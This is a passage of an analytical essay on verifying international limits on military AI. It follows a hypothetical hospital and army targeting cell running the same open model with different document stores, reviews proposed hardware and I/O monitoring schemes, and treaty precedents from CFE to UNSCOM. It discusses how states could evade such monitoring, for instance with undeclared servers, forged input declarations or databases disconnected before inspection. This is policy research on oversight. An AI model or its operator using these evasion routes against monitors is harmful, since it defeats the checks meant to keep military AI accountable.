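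This case offers a good argument for a wider search. The warning about old information applied to many Iranian targets, so it gave commanders no particular reason to worry about this one. The 2019 note identified the specific problem. An officer in a hurry would probably find a message that the target is a school much harder to dismiss than the hundredth reminder that a record is old.

Even when two systems are connected, a search may not match their contents. If the analyst's note used the school's name and the target record used the name of the base, a search by name could miss it. A search by location would work better if both entries had coordinates and the software allowed for small differences between them. Comparing the target with a map is less reliable where a school actually shares a compound with a military base, because a map label doesn't show which building the planners mean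 to hit.

The reported sequence of events gives more reason to doubt that better retrieval would have prevented the strike. Staff examined the site several times after 2019 but left the record unchanged. The targeting system already included the warnings in MIDB and MARS, and commanders bypassed them. Better retrieval would have given the same people a more specific warning, but they would still have been under the same pressure. A rule that blocked approval until someone had rechecked the record would have been a stronger safeguard. But because months of checking remained, commanders would probably have wanted a way around that rule too.

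Central Command's handling of information after the strike also shows how people can limit what a search finds. Investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, but Central Command allowed only a handful of officers to see the results. Cohen's sources said the results could have helped commanders who were still attacking Iran avoid similar mistakes. They also said the Pentagon and Central Command were restricting planning details that the armed services normally shared. There can be good reasons to protect an investigation, but software that enforces access rights can't retrieve its findings for an officer who isn't allowed to read them, however many databases the software connects.

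### Belgrade, 1999

The US military had made a similar mistake long before it used language models. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The intended target was a Yugoslav arms-procurement office a few hundred metres away.

That June, Thomas Pickering, a senior US diplomat, gave the Chinese government the official explanation. Intelligence officers had used an unsuitable method to work out the office's position from its street address, and picked the wrong building. The databases they used to check the target did not reveal the mistake because none of them had the embassy's correct location. The embassy had moved in 1996 and American officials had visited the new building, but nobody had entered its address in the targeting databases. China did not accept that the bombing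 was an accident.

In Belgrade, planners had the wrong location for a real military target, while in Minab they apparently had the right location for a building that was no longer military. In both cases, someone in the US government knew what the building was, but the database used to check the target did not contain that fact. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress in July 1999 that database maintenance had suffered in recent years because the agencies' staff were spread too thin.

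## What would inspecting the model or the data centre reveal?

Inspectors who looked only at chips, weights and power use could not tell a hospital's AI system from an army's if the two differed only in the documents they search. Some proposals for checking AI agreements would also record what enters a model, and that record would show the difference. But a person or a program would have to read the record, which would contain some of the text that armed forces guard most closely.

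### One model, two users

Suppose a hospital and an army targeting cell each buy a server with eight identical AI chips, download the same open model and install the same search software. The hospital connects its system to patient notes, drug guidelines and a directory of nearby clinics, while the targeting cell connects its system to target records, a no-strike list and intelligence reports. Neither changes the weights. This case favours the inspection argument because the second premise, that civilian and military users run the same weights, is true here by assumption.

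Most of the proposals tested in this section come from three long studies. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) ask how states could locate chips, rule out large training runs and confirm that a test used the right model. MIRI argues that building powerful AI under present conditions would most likely kill everyone. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) cover rules on models, data and code. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues examine a range of possible agreements, from sharing chips to regulating weapons. All three teams assume that a government might use all its resources to cheat.

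Baker and colleagues' scheme would not cover either server, because it is meant for activities that occupy thousands of advanced chips for months. They set the threshold this high because a much lower one would mean policing consumer electronics. By their figures, 100 high-end gaming cards have the computing power of 33 Nvidia H100 chips, so about 24 cards would match one of these eight-chip servers. They also admit that small AI systems may often be enough for narrow military uses. To test the proposals fairly, we will assume that the agreement covers both servers anyway, perhaps because each is part of a large data centre.

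### Chips, training and power

Inspectors could count the chips at each site and install cameras to check that nobody moves them. Alternatively, the chips could report their own rough location by answering signals from servers around the world, since a longer delay suggests a greater distance. Scher and Thiergart warn that someone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location. With either method, a chip's location gives a clue to who owns it but is weak evidence of how it is used, because armies run hospitals on their bases and a targeting cell can rent space in a commercial data centre.

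Limits on training compute (the total calculation used to train a model) don't help tell the two sites apart either, because neither site was used to train a model. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the thresholds governments have set, such as 10^25 operations in the EU's AI Act and 10^26 in a since-revoked US order. None of them creates any duty for inference (running a finished model to get answers).

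Scher and Thiergart also suggest capping how much data can pass in and out of a group of, for example, 128 chips. A training run spread over many such groups has to exchange enormous amounts of data between them, while a service that answers in text needs to exchange very little. Retrieved passages are also text, so the hospital and the cell would both work normally under the cap.

Electricity use can help to distinguish training from inference. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the current flowing into an Nvidia H200 chip. But the hospital and the cell are both doing inference, and Baker and colleagues consider the distinction too coarse for most of the rules they discuss. A detailed trace might show that the hospital is busier in the daytime, or that the cell's inputs are longer, but it would be very hard to tell from the current whether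 a passage was medical or military.

### Fingerprints and tests of the model

Harack and colleagues describe hardware that could report a fingerprint of the model in use, a short code calculated from its weights. The codes from these two sites would match, which would still be useful because it would confirm the second premise for both. If the cell had fine-tuned its model on secret reports, the codes would differ, but they wouldn't show what the training had changed.

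A fingerprint of the main model would miss a library of adapters, the small files of extra weights that can hold the contents of a document. Another of the group's ideas, a hardware log of every model that has ever been in a machine's memory, might help. The log would list adapters if an agreement counted them as models.

States could also test each other's models, using a protected part of the chip that runs only code both sides have approved. The army's and the hospital's copies of the model would give the same answers to the same questions, apart from deliberate randomness. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* describes an experiment in which five language models played national leaders in simulated crises, and all five tended to escalate. Inspectors could detect such a tendency by testing either copy. It would matter much more to the army's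 neighbours than to the hospital's patients, but the test wouldn't show inspectors which copy helps to choose targets.

The same article compares the problem with telling apart two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25. They had an identical first stage, but a treaty banned only the SS-20, so inspectors distinguished them by their neutron radiation. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues more generally that treaty checks have relied on physical measurements and that AI offers nothing comparable. In the hospital case, the model corresponds to the shared first stage. Only the stored text differs, and no instrument outside the building can detect what that text is about.

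### Where the retrieved documents appear

Newer proposals for verification cover more than examining models, which is all the inspection argument considers. Baker and colleagues define "data" to include a model's training material and everything it receives and produces in use. One of their sample rules would restrict advanced models specialised for military purposes, possibly through limits on weapons data. If the rule applied only to training, it would not affect the targeting cell, whose model has no special training, but if it applied to inputs, it would cover every target record the cell retrieves.

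*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a detailed design for recording such inputs. A device would sit on every cable between a data centre and the outside world, just behind the point where the centre decrypts incoming traffic. The device turns each piece of traffic into a commitment, a short code that fixes the content without revealing it. Inspectors receive only the codes, and the inspected state keeps the text. Inspectors can later pick a code and demand that the state send the matching text to a separate secure facility, where software checks it without showing it to them. If the state has altered even one character, the text no longer produces the same code.

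What this device would record about the targeting cell depends on where the cell keeps its database. If the database is in another building, then when an officer asks a question, a search goes out over the cable and the target records come back the same way. The device makes a commitment for each of them. If the database is on a disk beside the chips, only the question and the answer might cross the cable. The device would have recorded the database if it first arrived by cable, but not if somebody carried it in, which Cankaya and colleagues leave to others to prevent.

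Other schemes would record text at different points:

| Scheme | Where it records text | Would it include retrieved target records? |
|---|---|---|
| Device at the edge of the data centre (Cankaya and colleagues) | On cables to the outside world | Yes, if they come from outside |
| Taps between servers (Baker and colleagues) | On cables inside the data centre | Yes, if the database is on another server and the sample includes them |
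| Certificates signed by the chips (Baker and colleagues) | At the chips, tying each answer to its model and input | Yes, wherever the database is |
| Inference transcripts (Harack and colleagues) | In a record of each exchange, with its full input and output | Yes |

The certificates have the best coverage, but they depend on the inspected state's own chips reporting accurately. Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features of current chips could withstand a determined government. They cite Intel's count of 55 flaws found in 2024 in features of this kind made by Intel and its rival AMD.

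Suppose the cell's model queries a structured database for the number of radars near a flight path and gets back "14". An inspector would learn almost nothing from the number, but could see from the query which table the model searched and what conditions it applied. A verification scheme that recorded only the final answer would lose the query, which is the best evidence.

### How much would inspectors have to check?

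Inspectors could work from samples. If a fraction p of the recorded exchanges break a rule and inspectors check k of them at random, their chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Cankaya and colleagues use this formula for false records. If one record in 1,000 is false, checking 3,200 records gives a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. A targeting cell would be easier to catch because it would use its target records all the time. Even if only one exchange in ten involved them, checking 29 exchanges would give a 95% chance of finding at least one that did. The calculation assumes that the checking software recognises target records and that the sample comes from everything the cell did.

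A document that no tap recorded is a harder case, because the cell could claim that the input had contained some harmless text instead. Inspectors could test the claim by running the model again on the declared input and comparing the answers. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) finds that outputs from several generations of Nvidia chips are exactly reproducible if the checker knows the conditions of the original run. This test would usually expose a false input when the answer was long, because hardly any other text would lead the model to write the same three paragraphs. It would be much less reliable for a short answer such as "14", which could just as well be the number of free beds on a ward. Baker and colleagues warn that a state might forge declarations in this way and call for further tests to prevent it.

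Re-running the model also requires the retrieved records, so the state cannot compromise by handing over its questions and answers with those records blacked out. Without them the input is incomplete, and the model will probably produce a different answer.

### Who would read the records?

Harack and colleagues want the checking done in a neutral data centre that the rival states build and guard together. The inspected state would send in its text, the other state would send in its tests, and only the results would come out, so neither government would see the other's material. The US would still have to put readable records of, say, Chinese bases into a building that China had helped to secure. The group says it isn't yet clear whether anyone could build such a facility.

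Baker and colleagues give two examples of inputs too sensitive to store without special care, medical data and classified intelligence, so the hospital and the targeting cell could raise much the same objection to storing their data. The proposed remedies include keeping the data for only a few days, letting its owners store it themselves, and exempting small data owners, who would only have to declare that they comply. The hospital and the cell might well both qualify for the exemption, and the cell would then certify its own compliance.

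Even a complete transcript may not show what a system is for. Harack and colleagues point out that the same exchange can be allowed in one setting and forbidden in another, as when a model finds a security flaw for a defender or for an attacker. Suppose a hospital and a military targeting cell both ask which clinics within 10 km of a certain point have emergency power. The hospital wants to move patients, while the cell might want to protect the clinics from a strike or, unlawfully, to attack them. Most other exchanges would be easier to classify, because the hospital's would usually contain patient notes and the cell's would contain aim points.

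People could reveal the difference without any of this equipment. The technician who connected the database and every officer who uses it know what it contains. Baker and colleagues propose protected channels for whistleblowers and interviews with staff, which states could set up faster than new hardware. These methods work best when many people know about a violation. OpenAI's GPT-4 had 287 named contributors, but a targeting cell might need only a dozen people, all vetted for secrecy.

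### A data centre with a weapon's secrets

Harack and colleagues judge that states could verify rules on computing in data centres after about five years of serious effort, but they expect only limited verification of AI-enabled weapons in the same period. Almost any detail of a weapon's design could help an enemy defeat it, and its owner can change the software after inspectors leave.

The targeting cell belongs partly in each category. Its server stays in one place and works like any other, so the methods for data centres suit it technically, but its records are probably at least as sensitive as a drone's design. The group hopes that armed forces could eventually prove they were following rules without revealing anything else, even the location of their computers. But it expects the methods available soonest to work better for civilian AI than for military AI. It also cautions that its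 main scheme is not enough on its own when a model uses outside tools, because they give data a way in and out. A remote target database is such a tool.

Ansari assesses 20 ways to monitor, verify or control AI in use. Fifteen rely on technology already in commercial service, but none of the 20 was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself, which is the situation in a targeting cell. The ratings are mostly one researcher's judgement, although a second person rated seven of the 20 and agreed exactly on five.

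### Which rules need the documents?

How much the secrecy of the documents matters depends on what an agreement forbids.

| Possible rule | What inspectors would need | Does the inspection argument defeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on training compute | The chips and an account of their use | No |
| Limit on model capability | The weights, or secure tests of them | No, but documents can add to what a model can do |
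| Ban on connecting models to targeting databases | A list of the stores each system can reach | Only if inspectors look at the model alone |
| Limits on what a database may contain | The records, or a proof about them | Yes |
| Rules judged by conduct in war | Evidence of the strike, then the records and orders behind it | Yes, for any check made before the war |

Inspectors could verify all three of the goals that Scher and Thiergart examine without seeing the documents. Scher and Thiergart chose these goals with the dangers of very advanced AI in mind, and what a targeting cell reads makes little difference to those dangers. A cap on the number of chips a state owns would be even simpler to verify. According to Baker and colleagues, inspectors would only have to confirm that the state had no hidden clusters, and could ignore what the declared chips were doing.

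Checking a limit on capability requires tests, but the testers can write their own documents, so no state would have to reveal a real record. They could give the model 50 invented reports about a fictional air-defence network and see how well it worked out where the radars had moved. The result could understate what the model does in service, because good guides to a database can make an unmodified model much more accurate, as Kim and colleagues found with business data. Ansari adds that software can make a modest model powerful by letting it use tools and keep a memory. Testers would therefore need the surrounding software as well as the weights.

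The proposed ban on connections is the most interesting case because it concerns the document store but not the contents of its records. Harack and colleagues suggest that operators declare an "inference plan" listing which model will run, on what hardware and for what kinds of request. An agreement could add a list of databases the system may reach, and a network device could block the rest. Inspectors would have to check that each listed database matched its owner's description. They wouldn't need to know which military bases were in a targeting database, since no declared system could use it.

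Such a ban would have other problems. An officer could copy a target record from one screen and paste it into a chatbot on another. The parties would also have to agree on what counts as a targeting database, and the US one, MIDB, lists hospitals and schools as well as targets. The most serious problem is that a state could run a second server that it never declared. Eight chips fit in a cupboard, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that chips, unlike nuclear material, emit no radiation that would help detect them at a border. The equipment's small size is the main obstacle to finding such a server, and opening every declared database would not help.

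The inspection argument is strongest for rules about what a database contains. If an agreement required armed forces to keep every hospital on a no-strike list, or to recheck each target record once a year, inspecting the weights or chips would not show whether they had done so. Inspectors would need the records, or some cryptographic way to prove a fact about them.

Evidence about conduct in war comes after the event. Airwars could identify the dead at Minab without seeing any American database, but investigators would need the target record, the warning and the orders to decide whether commanders had ignored a warning. Harack and colleagues discuss a proposal for keeping such evidence about AI-enabled weapons in a log. The weapon's owner would send out cryptographic commitments to the log's text while the weapon was in use and reveal the text later, perhaps after years, so that nobody could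 rewrite it in the meantime. A similar log for a targeting cell could preserve the model's exact inputs and outputs, but it would leave out anything an officer knew and never typed.

### Limits on the most capable models

The hospital and the cell use the same weights, so a limit on the weights applies to both. Inspectors would not have to find out which user was military or what either one was reading. This is a good reply to the claim that examining models misses what matters.

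If states agreed to cap training compute, they would also limit, to some extent, what future targeting cells could do with their records. Ovadia and colleagues found that a better model gets more out of the same documents, and skills such as reconciling conflicting reports come largely from training. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's study, from 2026, calls training compute a useful though imperfect proxy for capability, since the most capable models tend to be those trained on the largest scale.

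The cap would do little about models that already exist. The cell has its own copy of the weights, and nobody can recall it. Developers can also make up for some missing training by letting a model work longer on each answer. In Ansari's illustration, a system trained with 10^24 operations matches the capability of a model trained with 10^26, a hundred times as many, by sampling many answers or reasoning at greater length. And some military tasks don't need a very capable model. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps reported its large savings in targeting staff in 2022, before Maven included a chatbot.

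The cap would also apply to the hospital, which might have to go without a better diagnostic assistant. Governments could respond by asking for exemptions for medicine or for their own armed forces. Inspectors would then have to tell a hospital from a targeting cell after all, and to do that they would need to know what data each system was reading.

Weaker models would not necessarily make targeting less dangerous, either. An army might keep using AI and accept more mistakes. At Minab, a more capable model would probably have helped only if its input had included the analyst's note as well as the official entry.

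## Have states ever opened military data of this kind to others?

Rival governments have given each other detailed lists of their own tanks, missiles, units and bases, in some cases for decades. But no known arms control agreement has required a state to show a rival what it has learned about the rival's forces. The third premise of the inspection argument, that states will not show inspectors their document stores, doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of data.

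### Why inspections can endanger the inspected

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states refuse to let rivals inspect wherever they like because inspectors who come to check one thing also learn others, such as where a base is weakly defended, and their government could use that knowledge in a war. This would explain why rivals keep paying for arms races when they could save the money by agreeing at once to the settlement a race would lead to anyway. The usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, is not enough on its own, because a state could prove its honesty by allowing such inspections.

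In their model, one state might arm and another monitors it. Monitoring has to be good enough that the first state wouldn't benefit from arming secretly. It also has to reveal little enough that the monitoring state would rather keep the agreement than exploit what it has learned.

Suppose a secret weapons programme has a probability λ of succeeding in a given period. If it succeeds, the other side finds out. If it doesn't, the monitors detect it with probability τ. The cheater therefore loses the benefits of the agreement with probability

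λ + τ(1 − λ).

Cheating isn't worthwhile if this probability, multiplied by the value of the agreement, is at least as large as the expected gain from cheating. For example, if λ = 0.1, the agreement is worth 10, and cheating brings a gain of 60 if the programme succeeds and a loss of 1 for trying, the expected gain is 0.1 × 60 − 1 = 5. Monitors then need at least about a 44% chance of detecting the programme for 10 × (0.1 + 0.9τ) to reach 5. The units are arbitrary, and the example leaves out the model's discount for later payoffs.

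The inspected state's security limits how much monitoring it can allow. If it can safely allow monitoring that detects 60% of cheating, any level between 44% and 60% will work. If it can safely allow only 30%, no level will work, even though both sides would save money.

Coe and Vaynman find this conflict in talks from the 1920s to the 2000s. Between the world wars, Britain's Admiralty opposed inspections partly because they might have shown how low its stocks of war material had fallen. The great powers did limit large warships, which took years to build in open yards, so spies and newspapers could count them without inspectors. Much of this evidence is what officials wrote about their own motives, and they may have cited security when they had other reasons. New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* summarises Vaynman's 2026 book, which argues that uncertainty from domestic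 upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make agreements possible.

### What a target list would give away

A state could probably show inspectors very little of a target list. In a missile factory, the banned missile and the other secrets are separate objects, so a state can show one and hide the rest. But a Russian inspector who checked an American record of a Russian launcher would see the secret itself, and Russia could then move the launcher.

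Even the dates of entries could expose a source. If an entry changed the morning after a Russian commander discussed a move by phone, the commander would suspect that someone was listening, even if the record named no source. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to limits on AI training and warns that states must consider what a rival could use future AI systems to infer from stored data. This is a serious worry for target records, because software could compare the dates of a million entries with the rival's own phone logs and troop movements.

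How much monitoring an agreement needs depends on the rule. If armed forces had to recheck every target record once a year, breaking the rule in secret would bring little military advantage. Suppose the gain from successful cheating in the example falls from 60 to 20. The expected gain from cheating is then 1, which equals 10 × 0.1, so the agreement holds without inspectors. However, the model covers only deliberate cheating. The Minab record was apparently wrong through neglect, and a government that neglects its records may not know that it is breaking a rule.

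Leaders can also change their minds about how much they can safely show. In talks on intermediate-range missiles between 1980 and 1983, the US proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections of missile facilities. The Soviets refused, and American officials eventually decided they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and industrial processes. Both governments accepted narrower inspections in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. According to Coe and Vaynman, Soviet political leaders had concluded that their military resisted inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect its strength. A government might hide a target database full of old records for the same reason.

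### Data that rivals have exchanged

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), signed in 1990, limited NATO and the Warsaw Pact each to 20,000 tanks, 20,000 artillery pieces and 6,800 combat aircraft, and also limited other weapons. Under its *Protocol on Notification and Exchange of Information* (1990), each party told all the others how it organised the command of its land forces, including the designation of each unit and the headquarters it belonged to. This information is a large part of an order of battle, the kind of record that DIA compiles on foreign armies.

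The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Fact Sheet* (2022) lists the treaty's checks as on-site inspections, challenge inspections, satellites, and inspectors watching the destruction of weapons. *Vienna Document*, a page on Kris Yotam's wiki, says Russia completely stopped taking part in the treaty in 2015. Russia formally withdrew in November 2023, and NATO members then suspended the treaty on their side.

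The Vienna Document is a political commitment among the members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), including Russia and the US. According to the German Federal Foreign Office, members share detailed information each year on their armed forces, main weapon systems, military budgets, defence planning and planned manoeuvres. Other members check this information by inspecting a chosen area or visiting a unit, although the OSCE says the rules exclude some sensitive areas. From 1992 to 2012, members averaged 90 inspections and 45 evaluation visits a year.

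This document remains formally in place but has lost much of its value. In February 2022 Russia did not answer Ukraine's request for details of the build-up that preceded the invasion. The German Federal Foreign Office blames Russia for the failure to update the text since 2016. In April 2026 the Russian Delegation to the OSCE (2026) objected to an informal working group discussing modernisation and the exchange of military information, arguing that these subjects belonged to another OSCE body.

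New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the US and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the treaty provided for short-notice inspections at nuclear bases and regular exchanges of data on the number and status of the weapons. Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?* reports 18 inspections and two data exchanges a year.

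Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that under several nuclear arms control treaties the two countries reported the locations of all the weapons covered. Each therefore told the other the locations of bases the other would want to strike in a nuclear war. Satellites had already found the silos and airfields, so declaring them revealed little more, and the disclosures fit Coe and Vaynman's theory better than they may seem to.

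New START expired on 5 February 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* traces its decline to early 2023, when Russia suspended its participation and stopped sending data, and the US responded in kind. Russia demanded that the US end its support for Ukraine. President Putin also complained that the West had helped Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases and now wanted to inspect them. Coe and Vaynman describe this danger that inspections could help an adversary attack.

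Afterwards, the US used satellites and other intelligence to judge Russian compliance. It reported that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024. *Russia agrees to abide by expired New START nuclear arms limits* (Wolf, 2026) reports that Russia promised to respect the old limits if the US did, but neither country has a right to inspect the other.

The Federation of American Scientists considers on-site inspections politically implausible in the near future and suggests that the two countries could cooperate to make satellite monitoring easier. Countries can use satellites to count launchers and bombers, but not to see what a database contains.

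These exchanges also let governments check each other's declarations against their own secret files. A NATO analyst could compare Russia's declared regiments with the alliance's intelligence without showing Russia any of it. Complaining about a regiment missing from the declaration was harder, because the complaint might reveal what NATO had learned from a satellite or an informer. Coe and Vaynman cite research by Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson on this "disclosure dilemma", in which publishing evidence of cheating can make future cheating harder to detect.

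### Missiles aimed at the ocean

Treaties covered how many missiles each side had and where it kept them, but not their targets. In January 1994 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin separately promised that by 30 May neither country's strategic nuclear missiles would have targets set. The *Moscow Declaration* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1994) contains no provision for checking this.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Mutual Detargeting* reports that the US Trident I, Trident II and Peacekeeper missiles no longer contained target information. The older Minuteman III needed some target at all times to keep its guidance computer aligned, so the US set it to target points in the ocean. Either country could restore the old targets within seconds or minutes. US officials had said in advance that the effect would be mostly symbolic, according to an Associated Press report in the Roanoke Times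 (1993).

Clinton nevertheless told Americans at least 130 times that Russian missiles no longer threatened them. In a June 1997 debate, recorded in the Congressional Record as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998* (1997), Representative Curt Weldon objected that the Pentagon had told Congress it could not verify this. Weldon wanted more defence spending, so he had a reason to attack Clinton's claim. But Ron Dellums, who opposed the wording of Weldon's amendment, also accepted that the US couldn't verify such claims. *Russian nuclear missile de-targeting and the presidential narrative* (Waller, 1997) reports that General Igor Sergeyev, who commanded Russia's missile forces, said on American television in 1995 that he could retarget and launch most of his missiles in minutes.

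Supporters argued that a missile launched by accident would now miss its old target. Arms Control Association's *Yeltsin Offers (Confusing) Detargeting' Pledge* reports that Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command systems, replied that Russian missiles would automatically return to their previous targets. *How to lengthen the nuclear fuse* (Feiveson, 2000) states that missiles kept their wartime targets in computer memory. Feiveson's claim conflicts with the account of the Trident and Peacekeeper, unless it refers to Russian missiles or to computers outside the missiles.

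The U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022) says that the US, at least, still aimed its strategic missiles at the open ocean day to day.

This is the closest precedent for an agreement about stored target data, and the two governments could make it easily because neither had to show the other anything. If Russian inspectors had found a Trident's computer empty, they would have learned little, since the targets were still stored elsewhere. The Federation of American Scientists' *Russian Reactions to Minimal Deterrence Study* notes that the US nuclear war plan continued to include strikes on Russia. A ban on connecting language models to targeting databases would have a similar weakness, because an operator could disconnect the database before an inspection and reconnect it afterwards.

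### Covering part of a site

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, any member can request a challenge inspection of a site in another member's territory. The inspected state must let the inspectors in, but a compromise called managed access allows it to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. It may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and restrict chemical tests to whether banned substances are present. It can also ask inspectors to choose a sample of buildings instead of entering all of them. If it withholds anything, it must make every reasonable effort to show compliance in some other way.

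The INF Treaty used a similar idea at the Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, describes how 30 American inspectors lived beside the factory for 13 years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Coe and Vaynman report that the US had devised a sensor that could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones.

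Both methods rely on physical differences. A nerve agent leaves traces in pipes and tanks, and covering a computer with a sheet doesn't hide them. In a database, the text is the only evidence. The convention's protective measures include logging off computers, which would hide the records that inspectors of a document store would want to see.

A state could still show part of a record, or answer questions about it:

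| What inspectors see | What they could check | What they could not check |
|---|---|---|
| Number of records and dates of last review | Whether reviews are on schedule | Whether the reviews were correct |
| Category codes, with names and locations covered | How many hospitals the list contains | Whether it contains a particular hospital |
| Entries for hospitals that the inspectors name | Whether those hospitals are on the list | Whether planners use the same list for strikes |

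Naming hospitals looks like the most useful method, and it reveals little because the inspectors' government already knows where the hospitals are. That government could abuse the method by calling a hidden missile site a hospital to see how the other side answers. Encrypted declarations might reduce some of these problems.

Managed access has also seen little use in real disputes. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that states tend not to use such rights when the suspected violator has a powerful protector. They suggest that unusual computing activity should trigger AI inspections automatically, but no similar signal would reveal an outdated target record.

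### Spying through UN inspections in Iraq

The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), set up in 1991 to oversee Iraq's disarmament, became the standard example of the risk of admitting inspectors. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that the US had used UNSCOM's work to learn about Saddam Hussein's security services, and that this information had helped it choose targets for air strikes the previous month. Secretary-General Kofi Annan's spokesman rejected claims about what Annan himself believed (United Nations, *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM Assisting United States Intelligence*, 1999).

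The Arms Control Association's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* reports that the Clinton administration confirmed part of the story, saying it had installed equipment in Iraq, at UNSCOM's request, to intercept coded radio messages. It passed on the material relevant to disarmament and kept the rest. Officials blamed Iraq, because the same organisations guarded its weapons and its leader. Their defence illustrates Coe and Vaynman's problem, since anyone who listened for information about the weapons would also hear about the leader's security.

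In *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, Springer describes allegations from a second report, in March, that were more damaging to UNSCOM. American technicians had allegedly hidden antennas in equipment that carried pictures from UNSCOM's cameras. The antennas were said to intercept messages between Iraqi commanders and their units, without UNSCOM's knowledge and for purposes unrelated to its task. The White House and State Department wouldn't comment directly. Annan and two heads of UNSCOM denied knowing of any such interception and worried that the charges would make future agreements harder to verify. Time also reported that an operative from DIA, the agency that runs MIDB, had entered Iraq with an UNSCOM team.

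A weaker claim comes from Scott Ritter, a former inspector, who said that a team with nine CIA officials was in Iraq during a coup attempt in June 1996 and might have organised it. CBS News noted that he didn't provide proof of everything he said.

Iraq therefore had a security reason to obstruct inspectors even when it had no banned weapons. The office that hid Iraq's weapons programmes also protected Saddam, and almost every obstructed visit involved sites connected with his security. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, but senior American officials took its resistance as a sign of guilt. Coe and Vaynman argue that this misunderstanding contributed to the 2003 invasion. If a state refused to open its target database, inspectors would likewise have difficulty telling whether it had broken any rule.

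UNSCOM's experience also counts against letting a neutral body read the records and report only whether a state complies. A UN panel recommended in 1999 that inspectors should be UN employees wherever possible, not experts on loan from governments. The International Atomic Energy Agency is a better example. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how states give the agency itemised lists of the type, quantity and location of nuclear material at each facility, which it keeps confidential. But these lists mostly concern civilian material. A neutral body that held several countries' target records would attract every major spy service, and one leak could show a country which of its launchers an enemy had found.

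### Allies and national overseers

Governments share target intelligence with allies. MIDB, for example, has foreign users. Even inside UNSCOM, access to one American eavesdropping system depended on alliances, and only a few Americans, Britons, Australians and New Zealanders were allowed full use of it. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, a state can let an ally see more because the ally is unlikely to use the information in an attack.

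Some people outside the armed forces also have access because their job is to oversee the forces. In the US, they include GAO's auditors, the inspectors general of the Pentagon and DIA, and the congressional intelligence committees. But by law, the defence secretary can stop an audit by the Pentagon's inspector general that needs sensitive operational plans or intelligence if stopping it is necessary for national security, though Congress must then receive an explanation. GAO's review of MARS did not check whether the target records were accurate. Months after the Minab strike, members of Congress were still asking the Pentagon to release its findings.

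A national overseer could still give a rival some useful evidence. If an agreement required the US to recheck every target record annually, an inspector general could publish the share of records that were overdue without naming any targets. Other governments would have more reason to believe a report that embarrassed Washington, such as one finding that 30% were overdue, than one that reported perfect compliance. The Pentagon's admission to Congress that it couldn't verify the detargeting promise was believable for the same reason.

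But Russia or China couldn't check how the inspector general chose the sample or whether the Pentagon had provided every database. Even an honest inspector general might miss a separate store, like the tool that held the analyst's note about the school in Minab. The US would also want something in return, but neither Russia nor China has an auditor with a comparable record of publicly criticising its own armed forces, so the US would have less reason to believe their auditors' reports. Joint visits by auditors from both countries might help, but they would again raise the problem of letting a rival's officials near the records.

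### Which part of "never" survives?

The US has disclosed a fact about its targeting databases to a rival at least once. After the US bombed China's embassy in Belgrade, Thomas Pickering admitted to Beijing that the databases had lacked the embassy's correct location. The disclosure was narrow, and China couldn't verify it. Still, it shows that a government may reveal a fact about its target data when silence would do it more harm.

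States have shared data about their own forces with rivals, so it is plainly wrong to say that they never open such data. "Never" is also too strong for limited facts about a database. It is most convincing for current intelligence about the inspecting country, such as which of that country's launchers the inspected state has found. In none of the precedents did a government let a rival read such records, and Coe and Vaynman's theory gives a good reason to expect refusal. No-strike lists fall somewhere in between, but there is no treaty precedent for showing them to a rival.

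These precedents support an agreement less strongly in 2026 than they would have 20 years ago. CFE and New START no longer provide data, and Russia resists even discussing an update to the Vienna Document. China was not a party to any of the three, so the US and China would begin an agreement with less experience of mutual inspection than the US and Russia had when they signed New START.

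## Could a state prove something about a database without showing it?

Cryptography lets the owner of a database prove some facts about it to people who never see the records. For example, a state could prove that no hospital on an agreed list is in its targeting database, without revealing any of the targets. Computers can already do this for databases of a useful size. But a proof covers only the records the state chose to include, and it can't show that those records are accurate or that the armed force has no other database.

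### Fingerprinting a declaration

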